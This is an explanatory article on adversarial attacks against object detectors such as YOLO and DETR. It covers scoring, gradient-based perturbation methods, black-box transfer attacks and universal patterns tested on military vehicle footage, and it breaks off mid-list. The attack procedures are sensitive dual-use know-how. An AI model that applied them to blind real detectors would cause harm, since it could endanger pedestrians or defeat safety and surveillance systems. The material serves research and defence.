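# Adversarial attacks on object detection models and their testing by government and industry

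## How object detectors work and what it means to fool one

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label (person, bicycle, stop sign) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars use detectors to find pedestrians, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists medical imaging and video surveillance as other common uses. An adversarial attack on a detector is a change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, computed to make the model fail. Public bodies, including the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), now sponsor tests of how easily such attacks succeed.

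Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, ran a photograph of a cyclist through SSD300, a fast detector of the time, which drew boxes around both the rider and the bicycle. They then changed the pixel values by amounts too small for a viewer to notice, and SSD300 returned no box for either. When they did the same to a test set of 4,952 photographs, the standard accuracy score of another detector, YOLOv3, fell from 83.43% to 0.31%.

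SSD300 and YOLOv3 are old models, but *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports the same kind of collapse in two newer designs, DETR and DINO, under a perturbation too small to see.

### From a picture to a list of boxes

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is the easiest detector to follow because it works in separate steps. First, a convolutional network turns the picture into a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers in which each cell summarises the edges, textures and shapes around one spot. A picture of 1000 by 600 pixels gives a grid of about 60 by 40 cells. At every cell the model places nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three proportions, so it begins with roughly 20,000 candidates.

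A small network then gives each anchor an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds any object, and a correction that adjusts the box's edges to fit. Most high-scoring boxes cover the same few objects, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains.

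Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 50 pixels, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Ren and colleagues set the NMS limit at 0.7. That leaves about 2,000 proposals per picture, but the detector needs only the best 300 or so when it runs. The second stage takes the part of the feature map under each proposal, assigns a class with a confidence score, and adjusts the box again. A confidence threshold then removes weak detections, NMS removes any remaining duplicates, and the rest is the output.

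Running two stages takes time. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) dropped the proposal stage, and its design, YOLO, became the best-known family of one-stage detectors. The original version divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, so a single pass produces 98 boxes. A box's score is its own confidence multiplied by the class probability of its cell. YOLO ran at 45 frames per second, against 5 for Faster R-CNN with its larger network (on different graphics cards, so the comparison is rough). However, it had trouble with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, because each cell can predict only one class. NMS also mattered less in YOLO, adding only 2 to 3 points of accuracy. Later versions changed much of this design; YOLOv3, for instance, uses anchors and grids at several scales.

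DETR uses neither anchors nor NMS. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) feed convolutional features into a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, in which every part of the input can influence every other part. The transformer has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, and each outputs either a box with a class or "no object". For COCO, a standard image set with 80 classes, DETR uses 100 slots (*Object Detection with Transformers*, 2023). During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one slot, so a second slot that predicts the same object counts as an error. This teaches the network to avoid duplicates, so they don't have to be removed afterwards.

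*DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) refined this approach, partly by bringing back a kind of anchor as a starting point for the queries, and reached the best result on COCO at the time. According to *Corrupting Attention*, models descended from DETR now lead the main detection benchmarks.

| Step | Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | Original YOLO (one-stage) | DETR (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Convolutional network | Convolutional network | Convolutional network, then transformer |
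| Candidate boxes | About 20,000 anchors, cut to some 300 proposals | 98 boxes from a 7 by 7 grid | 100 query slots on COCO |
| Class and confidence | Second stage, for each proposal | Same pass as the boxes | Same pass as the boxes |
| Removal of duplicates | NMS | NMS | One-to-one pairing in training |

### How researchers score a detector

A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. The box that slid 50 pixels sideways is therefore a miss, even though half of it still lies on the object. A 100-by-100-pixel box can shift sideways by up to a third of its width and still count as correct.

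Redmon and colleagues point out that a small position error lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. A shift of 10 pixels leaves the large box with an IoU of 0.82, but it reduces the IoU of a 20-by-20-pixel box, such as one around a distant pedestrian, to 0.33.

Two ratios summarise how a detector does over many pictures. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose the test pictures contain four people and the detector returns five "person" boxes. Sort them by confidence and work out both ratios after each one:

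| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | No (a lamp post) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) summarizes the table in one number. It is the sum of the precision at each correct detection, divided by the number of real people, which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.69. The fourth person, whom the detector missed, lowers the score by adding nothing to the sum while still counting in the divisor. Benchmarks smooth the curve in slightly different ways, which can change the figure a little. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. If the same detector covers only people and cars, and its AP on cars is 0.81, its mAP is 0.75.

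If an attacker erases the two most confident detections, the detector misses two people it used to find, and the AP for people falls from 0.69 to 0.13. If the attacker instead leaves all five boxes alone and adds five false ones with a confidence of 0.99, the detector still finds everyone it found before, but the AP falls to 0.20. A fall in mAP therefore shows that something went wrong but gives very little indication of what.

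Most published figures come from tests on two image sets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, and its 2007 edition has about 5,000 pictures for training and validation and about 5,000 for testing. COCO is larger, and its pictures are more crowded. Its 2017 edition has 118,000 training pictures and 5,000 validation pictures, with an average of seven labelled objects per picture and a maximum of 63.

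Researchers also mean two different things by mAP. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give 0.5 as the usual threshold. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, define mAP as an average over several thresholds, which is the usual way to report COCO results. The stricter thresholds in that average lower the score. DINO's 63.3 on COCO therefore doesn't show that it is a worse detector than YOLOv3, which scores 83.43 on VOC.

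### The perturbation, its budget and the attacker's knowledge

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a model fail. In Winter and colleagues' formulation, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the loss L(x + δ, θ, y) without changing any pixel value by more than ε. Here x is the clean image, θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct answer, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's output is.

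That limit, ε, is called the perturbation budget. Chow and colleagues used ε = 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

The limit on the size of the change keeps an attack subtle, since without it anyone could blind a detector by painting the whole picture black. Under the same limit of 0.031, Chow and colleagues found that the damage also depended on how closely the perturbation was fitted to each picture. A single perturbation laid over every picture reduced YOLOv3's score on VOC to 14.16%, while perturbations tailored to each picture reduced it to 0.31%. SSD512, a version of SSD300 that takes larger pictures, scored 46.17% under the single perturbation and 9.90% under the tailored ones.

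The most common way to set a budget is to cap the largest change to any one pixel (the L∞ norm). An attacker may instead limit the total change over the picture, measured as a Euclidean distance (L2), or the number of pixels that change (L0). An adversarial patch may change pixels by any amount, but only inside one area.

Two papers that report the same budget, ε, may have tested attacks of different strength. Winter and colleagues found one method in which ε limits the change at each step of the computation but not the total, and another that ran with ε = 5 and produced changes of 7. They also doubt that the L∞ norm is a good model of what the human eye notices.

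How much the attacker knows is separate from the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters and its gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) study how to make pedestrians vanish from a detector's output. Their attacker also knows the post-processing steps, including NMS.

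In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. (Advai, the firm that ran an NCSC-sponsored test of five detectors, calls this "closed-box".) The attacker may still be able to submit images and read the boxes the model returns. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, a detector they do have, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target detector. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

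White-box access is probably an unrealistic assumption for a secret military model, but many detectors start as public downloads. Xu and colleagues, for example, took the official YOLOv8s, already trained on COCO, and trained it further on street scenes. An attacker who correctly guesses that an operator has done the same can download a similar model before sending the target any queries.

### The ways a detector can fail

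The main failures are usually called vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling, names that *LipSSD* (2026) traces to the work of Chow and colleagues. In a vanishing attack, the detector stops reporting objects that are there, as with the cyclist, so recall drops. A fabrication attack fills the picture with boxes around nothing, so precision drops.

Mislabelling changes the class the detector assigns to an object. Chow and colleagues got YOLOv3 to label a stop sign as an umbrella. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) adds the condition that the boxes stay in place, so the detector still locates the object correctly but misidentifies it. An attacker who doesn't need a specific error can also accept any wrong output, usually a mixture of all three.

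The attacks were about equally effective against YOLOv3. Its mAP on VOC fell from 83.43% to 0.31% under vanishing, 1.41% under fabrication, and 4.58% or 1.73% under mislabelling, depending on which wrong label the attackers chose. These errors would have very different consequences on the road. A car may not brake if its detector misses a pedestrian, and it may brake hard in moving traffic if its detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there.

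Two other attacks exploit the way NMS works. An attacker can raise the confidence of badly placed candidates so that NMS keeps them and deletes the well-placed ones, in which case the object keeps its label but gets a shifted box. An attacker can also create so many boxes that NMS takes too long to sort through them, which matters when a system has to respond in real time. Nguyen and colleagues class this slowdown as an attack on availability rather than on the integrity of the answers. DETR doesn't use NMS, so it can't be slowed down this way.

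An object detector can be fooled in more ways than an image classifier. A classifier gives one label for the whole picture, so an attack succeeds only by changing that label. A detector has to decide, for each object, whether something is there, where it is and what it is. Its training loss normally has a term for each of those decisions, and an attacker can target any one of them or all at once. *ODPure* (2026) also argues that having to both name and locate objects widens the attack surface.

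A detector isn't necessarily easier to fool than a classifier. The attacker has more targets but also more to suppress, because dozens of candidate boxes may cover the same person. Xu and colleagues describe how this can make an attack fail. If the attack lowers the score of the best box, an overlapping box that NMS would have deleted can survive, and the detector still reports the person. The detector's design may also matter. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack than one-stage detectors, possibly because each feature in a two-stage detector draws on a smaller part of the image.

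Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on how success is defined. Xu and colleagues count a person as vanished if, after the confidence threshold and NMS, no remaining "person" box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. This test is stricter than checking whether one particular box is gone, because it also accounts for neighbouring boxes that survive the attack. But a "person" box that has shifted sideways by half its width has an IoU of only 0.33 with the true box, so the pedestrian counts as vanished even though a braking system might well react to the shifted box.

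Xu and colleagues also count an attack on an image as successful if the detector misses even one person in it. On a crowded street, that is much easier than making the detector miss everyone, though it may be all that matters to a single pedestrian.

A large fall in mAP does not always mean that an attack has made objects disappear. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier disappearance attack that its inventors had judged by the fall in mAP. Much of what they found was duplicate detections and phantom boxes beside the objects, which lower the score without hiding anything. They instead count disappearances object by object.

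They examined a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the finished model fails whenever a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in the picture. An attack on inputs needs no access to the training process and does not change the model.

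## Computing a perturbation from the detector's own gradients

An attack on inputs doesn't change the model's weights, but it can use the same calculation that produced them. To train a detector, engineers run an image through it and measure its error with a loss function. They then calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. An attacker with white-box access keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. Chow and colleagues describe their attacks as the training process in reverse.

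Back-propagation, which computes gradients by working backwards through the network's layers, can continue past the first layer to the input image, so the attacker doesn't need special software.

### The loss and its three parts

As before, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget ε that maximizes L(x + δ, θ, y). In most detectors, L is a weighted sum of three parts, and Winter and colleagues give a typical formula for each.

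For each box that belongs to a real object, the classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector assigns to the correct class. If the detector assigns a pedestrian a 0.9 probability of being a person, the loss is 0.11, and it rises to 2.30 if that probability drops to 0.1.

The objectness loss covers every candidate box, including the empty ones. For a box that contains an object, the loss is −log(o), where o is the objectness score, and for an empty box it is −log(1 − o). An empty box on a stretch of road adds 0.02 to the loss when its score is 0.02, but it adds 3.91 if the attacker pushes its score to 0.98.

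The localisation loss compares the centre coordinates, width and height of the predicted box with those of the true one. In Winter and colleagues' version, a difference z adds 0.5z² to the loss when |z| is smaller than 1 and |z| − 0.5 otherwise, so one badly wrong box can't dominate the total. YOLOv3 uses squared errors but takes the square root of the width and height first, which makes an error of a few pixels count for more on a small box than on a large one.

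In DETR, where "no object" is one of the possible classes, the classification loss also does the job of the objectness loss.

An attacker usually won't have hand-drawn boxes for the picture under attack, so Chow and colleagues use the detector's own output on the clean picture as the correct answer y.

### A single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published the simplest way to raise the loss. They worked on image classifiers, but their formula applies to any network trained with gradients:

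δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, θ, y))

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. Run the clean picture x through the network and compute the loss L.
2. Back-propagate to the picture. The result, ∇ₓL, has one number for each colour value of each pixel. A positive number means that raising the value slightly would increase the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it would.
3. Discard the sizes of these numbers and keep only their signs, +1 or −1.
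4. Multiply the signs by ε and add the result to the picture.

Nearly every colour value moves by the full ε, even where it has little influence on the output, because ε caps each value separately. Changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change at another, so the attacker does best by changing every value as much as ε allows.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25, it made one of their networks misread 89.4% of handwritten digits. That would be a very large change to a photograph, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. On its own, the attack is now mainly of historical interest, but many later attacks repeat the same step.

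### Why tiny changes add up

An invented example shows how changes this small can matter. Suppose a detector takes 640 by 640 pixel images, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 1,228,800 input numbers. Suppose also that the raw score behind one "person" box is linear, meaning that it is the sum of the input numbers, each multiplied by a fixed weight. In a linear model the weights are also the gradients, and here their average absolute size is 0.0003. The attacker sets ε = 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

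Changing one input number by 0.01 moves the score by about 0.000003, which is nothing. But the attacker chooses the direction of every change so that each one lowers the score, and the total is

0.01 × 0.0003 × 1,228,800 ≈ 3.7.

The detector converts a raw score s into a confidence with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A confidence of 0.88 corresponds to a score of 1.99. The attack lowers the score to −1.69, which gives a confidence of 0.16. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 then no longer reports the person.

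Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If all the weights are equally large and each input number moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The score typically shifts by about 0.003, roughly a thousandth of the attacker's shift, and the confidence stays at 0.88.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the score by ε·m·n. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of inputs. In the example, the score for a picture of 320 by 320 pixels with the same average weight would fall by only a quarter as much, and the confidence would fall to 0.74.

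They also tested a logistic regression, for which this arithmetic is exact because the model is linear up to its final step. It confused handwritten 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases, and a single gradient step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate to 99%.

Real detectors are not linear, though Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks come close because designers prefer components that behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that claim by examining how networks behave along the straight line from a clean input to its perturbed version. These networks consist of many linear pieces joined together. The two inputs lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more joins than a line in a random direction did. The example above therefore shows how small changes can accumulate, but its multiplication can't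 predict how far a real detector's confidence will fall.

### Many small steps

If the gradient changes along the way, the directions computed at the clean picture will be wrong for part of the journey. The remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. This is projected gradient descent:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, θ, y)))

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps and α is the size of a step. Chow and colleagues used ε = 0.031, α = 0.008 and at most ten steps. With those settings, the procedure runs as follows:

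1. Start from the clean picture. (Some attacks start from a random point within the budget.)
2. Run the current picture through the detector and compute the gradient there, not at the clean picture.
3. Move every colour value by 0.008 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than 0.031 from its original. A value that began at 0.500 has to stay between 0.469 and 0.531. This is the "projection" in the name.
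5. Stop if the detector fails in the intended way or after the tenth step. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Ten steps of 0.008 would add up to 0.08, more than twice the budget, so the fourth line is needed. A value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit on the fourth step. The remaining steps let other values reverse direction when their gradients change sign.

The plus sign is for an attacker who will accept any error. An attacker who wants a particular wrong output replaces y with that output and changes the plus to a minus, because the loss then measures how far the detector's output is from the one the attacker wants, and the attacker is trying to reduce it.

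Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) modified this method in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*. Their attack uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, so influential pixels change more than unimportant ones. It alters only the pixels inside boxes that the detector currently reports. Instead of capping the change to each pixel, it stops when the whole picture reaches a chosen level of distortion or when enough detections have failed. They report success rates of up to 100% with white-box access, in tests that included YOLOv8.

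### Choosing the loss to choose the failure

All these attacks use much the same update rule. The quantity that the attacker differentiates determines whether the detector misses objects, reports extra ones or mislabels them.

Dense Adversary Generation, one of the first attacks designed for detectors, aims at mislabelling. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated a detector as a classifier that runs on many boxes at once. For each picture they draw a random pairing of classes, so that every dog, say, should become a train. For each proposal on a real object they take the raw score of the correct class, subtract the raw score of the assigned wrong class, and add up the results. The attack lowers that sum. (Their list of classes includes "background", so an object paired with it should disappear rather than change its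 name.)

At each step, the attack includes only the proposals that still have the correct label, since the others are already misclassified. It scales each step so that the largest change to any colour value is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and it stops when no correct label remains or after 150 steps. It sets no fixed limit (ε) on the size of the perturbation, but in the paper's example every colour value changes by less than 10.

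Unlike an image classifier, Faster R-CNN proposes boxes in its first stage, and changing the picture also changes which boxes it proposes. The detector may then recognise the object correctly in one of the new boxes. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked far more proposals than the detector would normally use. They raised the overlap limit for NMS in the first stage from 0.7 to 0.9 so that it deleted fewer boxes, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. Any new proposal was then likely to lie within a few pixels of one they had already attacked.

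The attack reduced the mAP of one version of Faster R-CNN from 69.14% to 5.92%. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the values within each perturbation and added the shuffled versions to the same pictures, the detector's mAP was 68.68%. As in the example with random noise, a change of the same size did almost no harm without the original arrangement.

Chow and colleagues' TOG suite (2020) gets three different failures from YOLOv3 by changing the target and the direction of the loss.

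In a vanishing attack, the target is an empty list of objects. The classification and localisation losses apply only to boxes that should contain an object, so an empty target leaves only the objectness loss for empty boxes. This loss is lowest when every objectness score is 0, so reducing it lowers the score of every candidate box in the image.

A fabrication attack measures the loss against the detector's own output on the clean image and changes the image to increase that loss. One way to do this is to raise the objectness of empty boxes, and because most candidate boxes are empty, the image fills with false detections. A drop in a real object's score increases the loss too, so the detector may also miss some real objects.

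To cause mislabelling, the attacker sets a target that keeps the boxes from the clean image but gives each a wrong label, then perturbs the image to lower the loss against that target. The wrong label can be the one to which the detector assigns the lowest probability or the second highest.

Winter and colleagues re-measured TOG in 2026. With white-box access to the original YOLOv3 implementation, the untargeted version, which accepts any error, reduced mAP from 78.72% to 1.88%. The versions with a specific goal did less damage than in 2020. YOLOv3's mAP was 17.22% under vanishing, 16.44% or 20.53% under mislabelling and 37.09% under fabrication, while all of Chow and colleagues' figures were below 5%. The clean scores also differ (78.72% in 2026 against 83.43% in 2020), so the two set-ups were not identical, and the figures alone don't show what caused the gap. Both studies found severe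 losses on the model for which the attacker computed the perturbation. The losses were not severe on other models, so Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their main comparison.

Winter and colleagues also describe two attacks on NMS. One, Daedalus (2021), shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap. Suppose two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels lie on the same car, 20 pixels apart. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 deletes one of them. If the attack shrinks both to 20 by 20 pixels around the same centres, they touch without overlapping, so the IoU is 0 and NMS keeps both. When this happens to many candidates, the detector outputs a dense mass of tiny false detections.

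Phantom Sponges (2023) uses a similar idea to slow the detector down. Its loss has one term that increases the number of candidates reaching NMS and another that reduces the overlap between them. NMS deletes overlapping boxes, and each deletion leaves it with fewer comparisons to make. If it can't delete any, a simple version has to compare every pair of boxes, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 candidates and about 50 million for 10,000.

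Phantom Sponges is also designed to preserve the real detections, so that the output still contains the right objects but arrives late. It computes a single perturbation for all images and limits its total size (the L2 norm) rather than the change to each pixel. In Winter and colleagues' tests, it reduced YOLOv3's mAP by only 16%, but mAP doesn't measure delay.

| Failure | Attack | Quantity that the attacker computes | Direction |
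|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | Dense Adversary Generation | Score of the correct class minus score of a chosen wrong class, over many proposals | Down |
| Mislabelling | TOG | Loss against the clean boxes with wrong labels | Down |
| Vanishing | TOG | Loss against an empty list | Down |
| Fabrication | TOG | Loss against the clean output | Up |
| Dense false boxes | Daedalus | Size of the predicted boxes | Down |
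| Slow NMS | Phantom Sponges | Number of candidates that reach NMS | Up |
| Slow NMS | Phantom Sponges | Overlap between candidates | Down |

### AFOG and the transformer detectors

Most of these attacks were developed before transformers led the detection benchmarks. AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), a 2025 attack, works on both transformers and older detectors. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues start from projected gradient descent, which they credit to Madry and colleagues (2018), and add a second thing for the attacker to learn besides the perturbation.

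Ordinary projected gradient descent changes every pixel by a step of the same size. AFOG keeps a perturbation P and an "attention map" A, with one multiplier for each pixel value. The attacked picture is x + A × P, multiplied value by value and then pulled back within ε. P starts as random noise and A starts as 1 everywhere. At each step the attacker computes gradients for both, so the multipliers grow where a change does more damage and shrink where it does less. This map is part of the attack and is separate from the transformer's attention mechanism.

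The loss compares boxes and classes with the detector's clean output. A vanishing version uses an empty list instead, as in TOG. The fabrication version treats every prediction that the confidence threshold would normally remove as a certain detection.

Yahn and colleagues tested AFOG on twelve transformer detectors, using ten steps and ε = 0.031. The basic version of DETR fell from 42.1% to 4.1% on COCO. EVA, which has over a billion parameters, fell from 62.1% to 12.2%, and DETA, the most resistant to the standard attack, fell from 62.9% to 25.6%. The vanishing version of the attack reduced DETA to 3.7%. Attacking one picture took about 1.5 seconds for DETR and 54 seconds for EVA.

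The learned map accounts for only a small part of this damage. Without it, AFOG is close to the ordinary iterated method. Yahn and colleagues found that the map improved the attack by 15.1% on average, measured as a relative difference in the remaining mAP, which is less than one percentage point when the remaining mAP is around 5%. Their comparison with eleven earlier attacks on DETR and another transformer also favors AFOG, because some of those attacks had to compute their perturbations on a different model, while AFOG used DETR's own gradients. Dense Adversary Generation, one of the attacks with this disadvantage, left DETR with 28.6%. The attacks that had access to the model they attacked are a fairer comparison, and the best of them left DETR with 21.0%. On YOLOv3, the older TOG did slightly better than AFOG, leaving 0.56% compared with AFOG's 2.28% (2.62% in the paper's text).

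Yahn and colleagues also examined DETR's own attention during an attack. At first, it strongly linked a point on an elephant to the rest of the elephant, but by the eighth step that link had gone. They call this "catastrophic forgetting", a misleading name because the attack doesn't change the model's weights, and DETR would still recognise the elephant in the next clean picture. When AFOG failed, it was usually because it had left the main subject of the picture intact. In one case, the map missed a fire hydrant and DETR continued to detect it.

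Winter and colleagues found a bigger weakness when they re-tested AFOG on DETR. The detector resizes each picture before processing it, and AFOG computes its perturbation on the resized version. DETR's mAP was 13.23% on the attacked pictures at that size, but 66.56% after Winter and colleagues resized them back to their original dimensions. DETR scores 80.3% on clean pictures elsewhere in their paper. Relative to that score, the attack lost about four fifths of its effect, even though its budget was nearly four times the one Yahn and colleagues used (30 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, against about 8).

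This is probably because resizing blends neighbouring pixels. If the perturbation raises one pixel and lowers the next, the average of the two is close to the original. An attacker who can only alter the file or the camera's video stream would have to account for the resizing when computing the perturbation, while one who can insert data directly into the detector after the resizing step would not.

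### One perturbation for many distances and vehicles

An attacker who wants to disrupt a live camera may not have time to compute ten rounds of gradients for every frame. TOG has a universal version that builds one pattern to use on all pictures. It goes through thousands of training pictures, and for each one it finds the change that would make the objects vanish, adds that change to the shared pattern and clips the pattern to the budget. Building the pattern for one version of YOLOv3 took Chow and colleagues eight hours. Adding it to a new picture took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for an attack tailored to the picture.

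A shared pattern is only useful if it works on objects that the attacker didn't train it on. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested this on military footage. The videos show nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a pickup truck and an SUV, each driving in a circle 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the cameras. The cameras recorded in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and night. The researchers trained YOLOv3 to detect the vehicles, then used TOG to compute patterns that would make it miss them.

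They first set a limit on how much the pattern could change pixel values. On daytime infrared images, YOLOv3 had a mAP of 59% without an attack. A limit of 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255 reduced it to 39%, a limit of 6 to 16%, and a limit of 8 to 3%. They chose 8 because the pattern became easier to see from 9 upwards. Chow and colleagues had used almost exactly the same limit on ordinary photographs.

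To test sensitivity to scale, they trained a pattern only on vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at seven other distances. The average mAP fell from 55% to 7%, and the average reduction was 88.6%. The smallest reduction was 77.8%, at 2,500 metres. At 4,500 metres the reduction was 100%, but the detector had scored only 10% there without the pattern. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95%, but the median of the paper's figures for the seven distances is 90%. A pattern of random noise with the same limit lowered mAP by only 0.85%.

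To see whether a pattern worked across vehicle types, they trained one on two vehicles, the SUV and a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle, and tested it on the other seven. The average reduction was 97.4% in infrared by day, 86.9% in infrared by night, and 75.2% in visible light, where the detector was better to start with. The BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, was fairly hard to hide in visible light, and the detector kept a mAP of 41% on it.

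So the pattern doesn't depend much on the size or type of the vehicle, at least in this footage. But all the vehicles drove the same kind of circle in front of the same cameras, and van Lier and colleagues note that the recordings contain no rain or haze. The detector was also old, and they don't know how well the attack would work on a stronger model.

The patterns were much less effective on types of recording they weren't trained on. A pattern trained on infrared by day reduced mAP by 39% at night and by 29% in visible light. A pattern trained on visible light reduced it by only 7% in infrared by day and 2% at night. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that the attack fails when the camera changes, but they had also trained a separate YOLOv3 for each type of recording. Both the images and the detector's weights therefore changed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

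To use such a pattern in the field, an attacker would need a copy of the detector and a way to alter its video. Van Lier and colleagues consider this unlikely in a well-protected military system but list several ways it could happen. An insider at a partner organisation could leak the model, or an enemy could extract it from captured equipment. The attacker could then plant the pattern through a software update or during maintenance. After that, the attacker would no longer need the model, only the video stream.

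The operators might still notice the attack. The pattern adds fine detail that a camera's optics wouldn't normally produce, so attacked frames may take up more space after compression. The operators would also soon become suspicious if the detector stopped reporting every vehicle at once, including those in plain view of its crew. Van Lier and colleagues suggest hiding only certain types of vehicle as a next step.

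## Attacking a detector without access to it

An attacker who can't obtain the target detector can't compute its gradients. Some attacks instead compute the perturbation on surrogate models, some refine a perturbation using the target's outputs, and some do both.

### Computing the perturbation on surrogates

Detectors trained on similar images tend to rely on similar features, so a change that misleads one may mislead another. But a surrogate's gradients also reflect details that other models don't share, and a perturbation that depends on those details won't mislead those models.

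TOG transfers badly even between two implementations of the same design. Its untargeted version reduced the original YOLOv3's mAP to almost zero, but when Winter and colleagues tried it on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a software library of ready-made detectors, mAP fell only from 75.84% to 59.47%. The vanishing version left mAP at 66.87%, and both mislabelling versions left it at about 70%. The two models presumably have different weights, and the two programs may also prepare images differently. An attacker who correctly guesses which public design an operator uses may therefore still fail with an attack like TOG.

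A common remedy is to attack several surrogates at once, so that the perturbation can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The attacker minimizes a weighted sum:

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + αₘLₘ

Here L₁ is the attacker's loss on the first surrogate, which is low when the surrogate gives the wrong output that the attacker wants. The weights α are positive and add up to 1.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much extra surrogates help. Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 lowered DETR's mAP by 16.61%. With two more surrogates, SSD and FCOS, the drop grew to 25.47%. (These drops, like most of those below, are relative to the clean score. A detector that goes from 80% to 40% has a drop of 50%.)

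### Learning from the target's answers

Without gradients, an attacker can still try changes to an image and keep the ones that work. Evaporate Attack (2020) does this with a genetic algorithm, which recombines the most successful changes, and particle swarm optimisation, which moves candidate changes towards the best ones found so far.

This kind of search is much easier if the target returns confidence scores. If a change lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.85, the attacker knows it helped, even though the system still detects the pedestrian. If the system only sounds an alarm, the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the attack succeeds.

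The search can also take a very large number of queries. According to Nguyen and colleagues, several studies allowed between 5,000 and 100,000. At ten pictures a second, 100,000 queries would take almost three hours. Nguyen and colleagues consider such numbers impractical because a defender could easily notice, and they allowed only ten queries in their own tests. An attack called ZQA (2022) doesn't query the target at all. It estimates in advance which objects and wrong labels are most likely to work, then makes a single attempt.

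### OSFD, EBAD and CAA

Three recent attacks try to overcome the weakness that TOG has.

OSFD (Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion, 2024) attacks the surrogate's internal features. Detectors differ most in their later stages, where some use anchors and NMS and others use query slots, but they all start with a backbone, the network that turns the picture into a feature map. OSFD weakens the features that matter most for recognising an object and strengthens those around them, which produces false detections. It does this with a loss function and data augmentation, which supplies altered versions of the picture. A setting called k controls the amplification. In Winter and colleagues' tests on YOLOv3 with white-box access, raising k from 1 to 3 reduced the remaining mAP from 20.2% to 6.6%.

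EBAD (Ensemble-based Black-box Attacks on Dense Prediction, 2023) aims at mislabelling and combines surrogates with queries:

1. Compute a perturbation that lowers the weighted loss over all the surrogates.
2. Submit the picture to the target and read how far its output still is from the wrong label the attacker wants.
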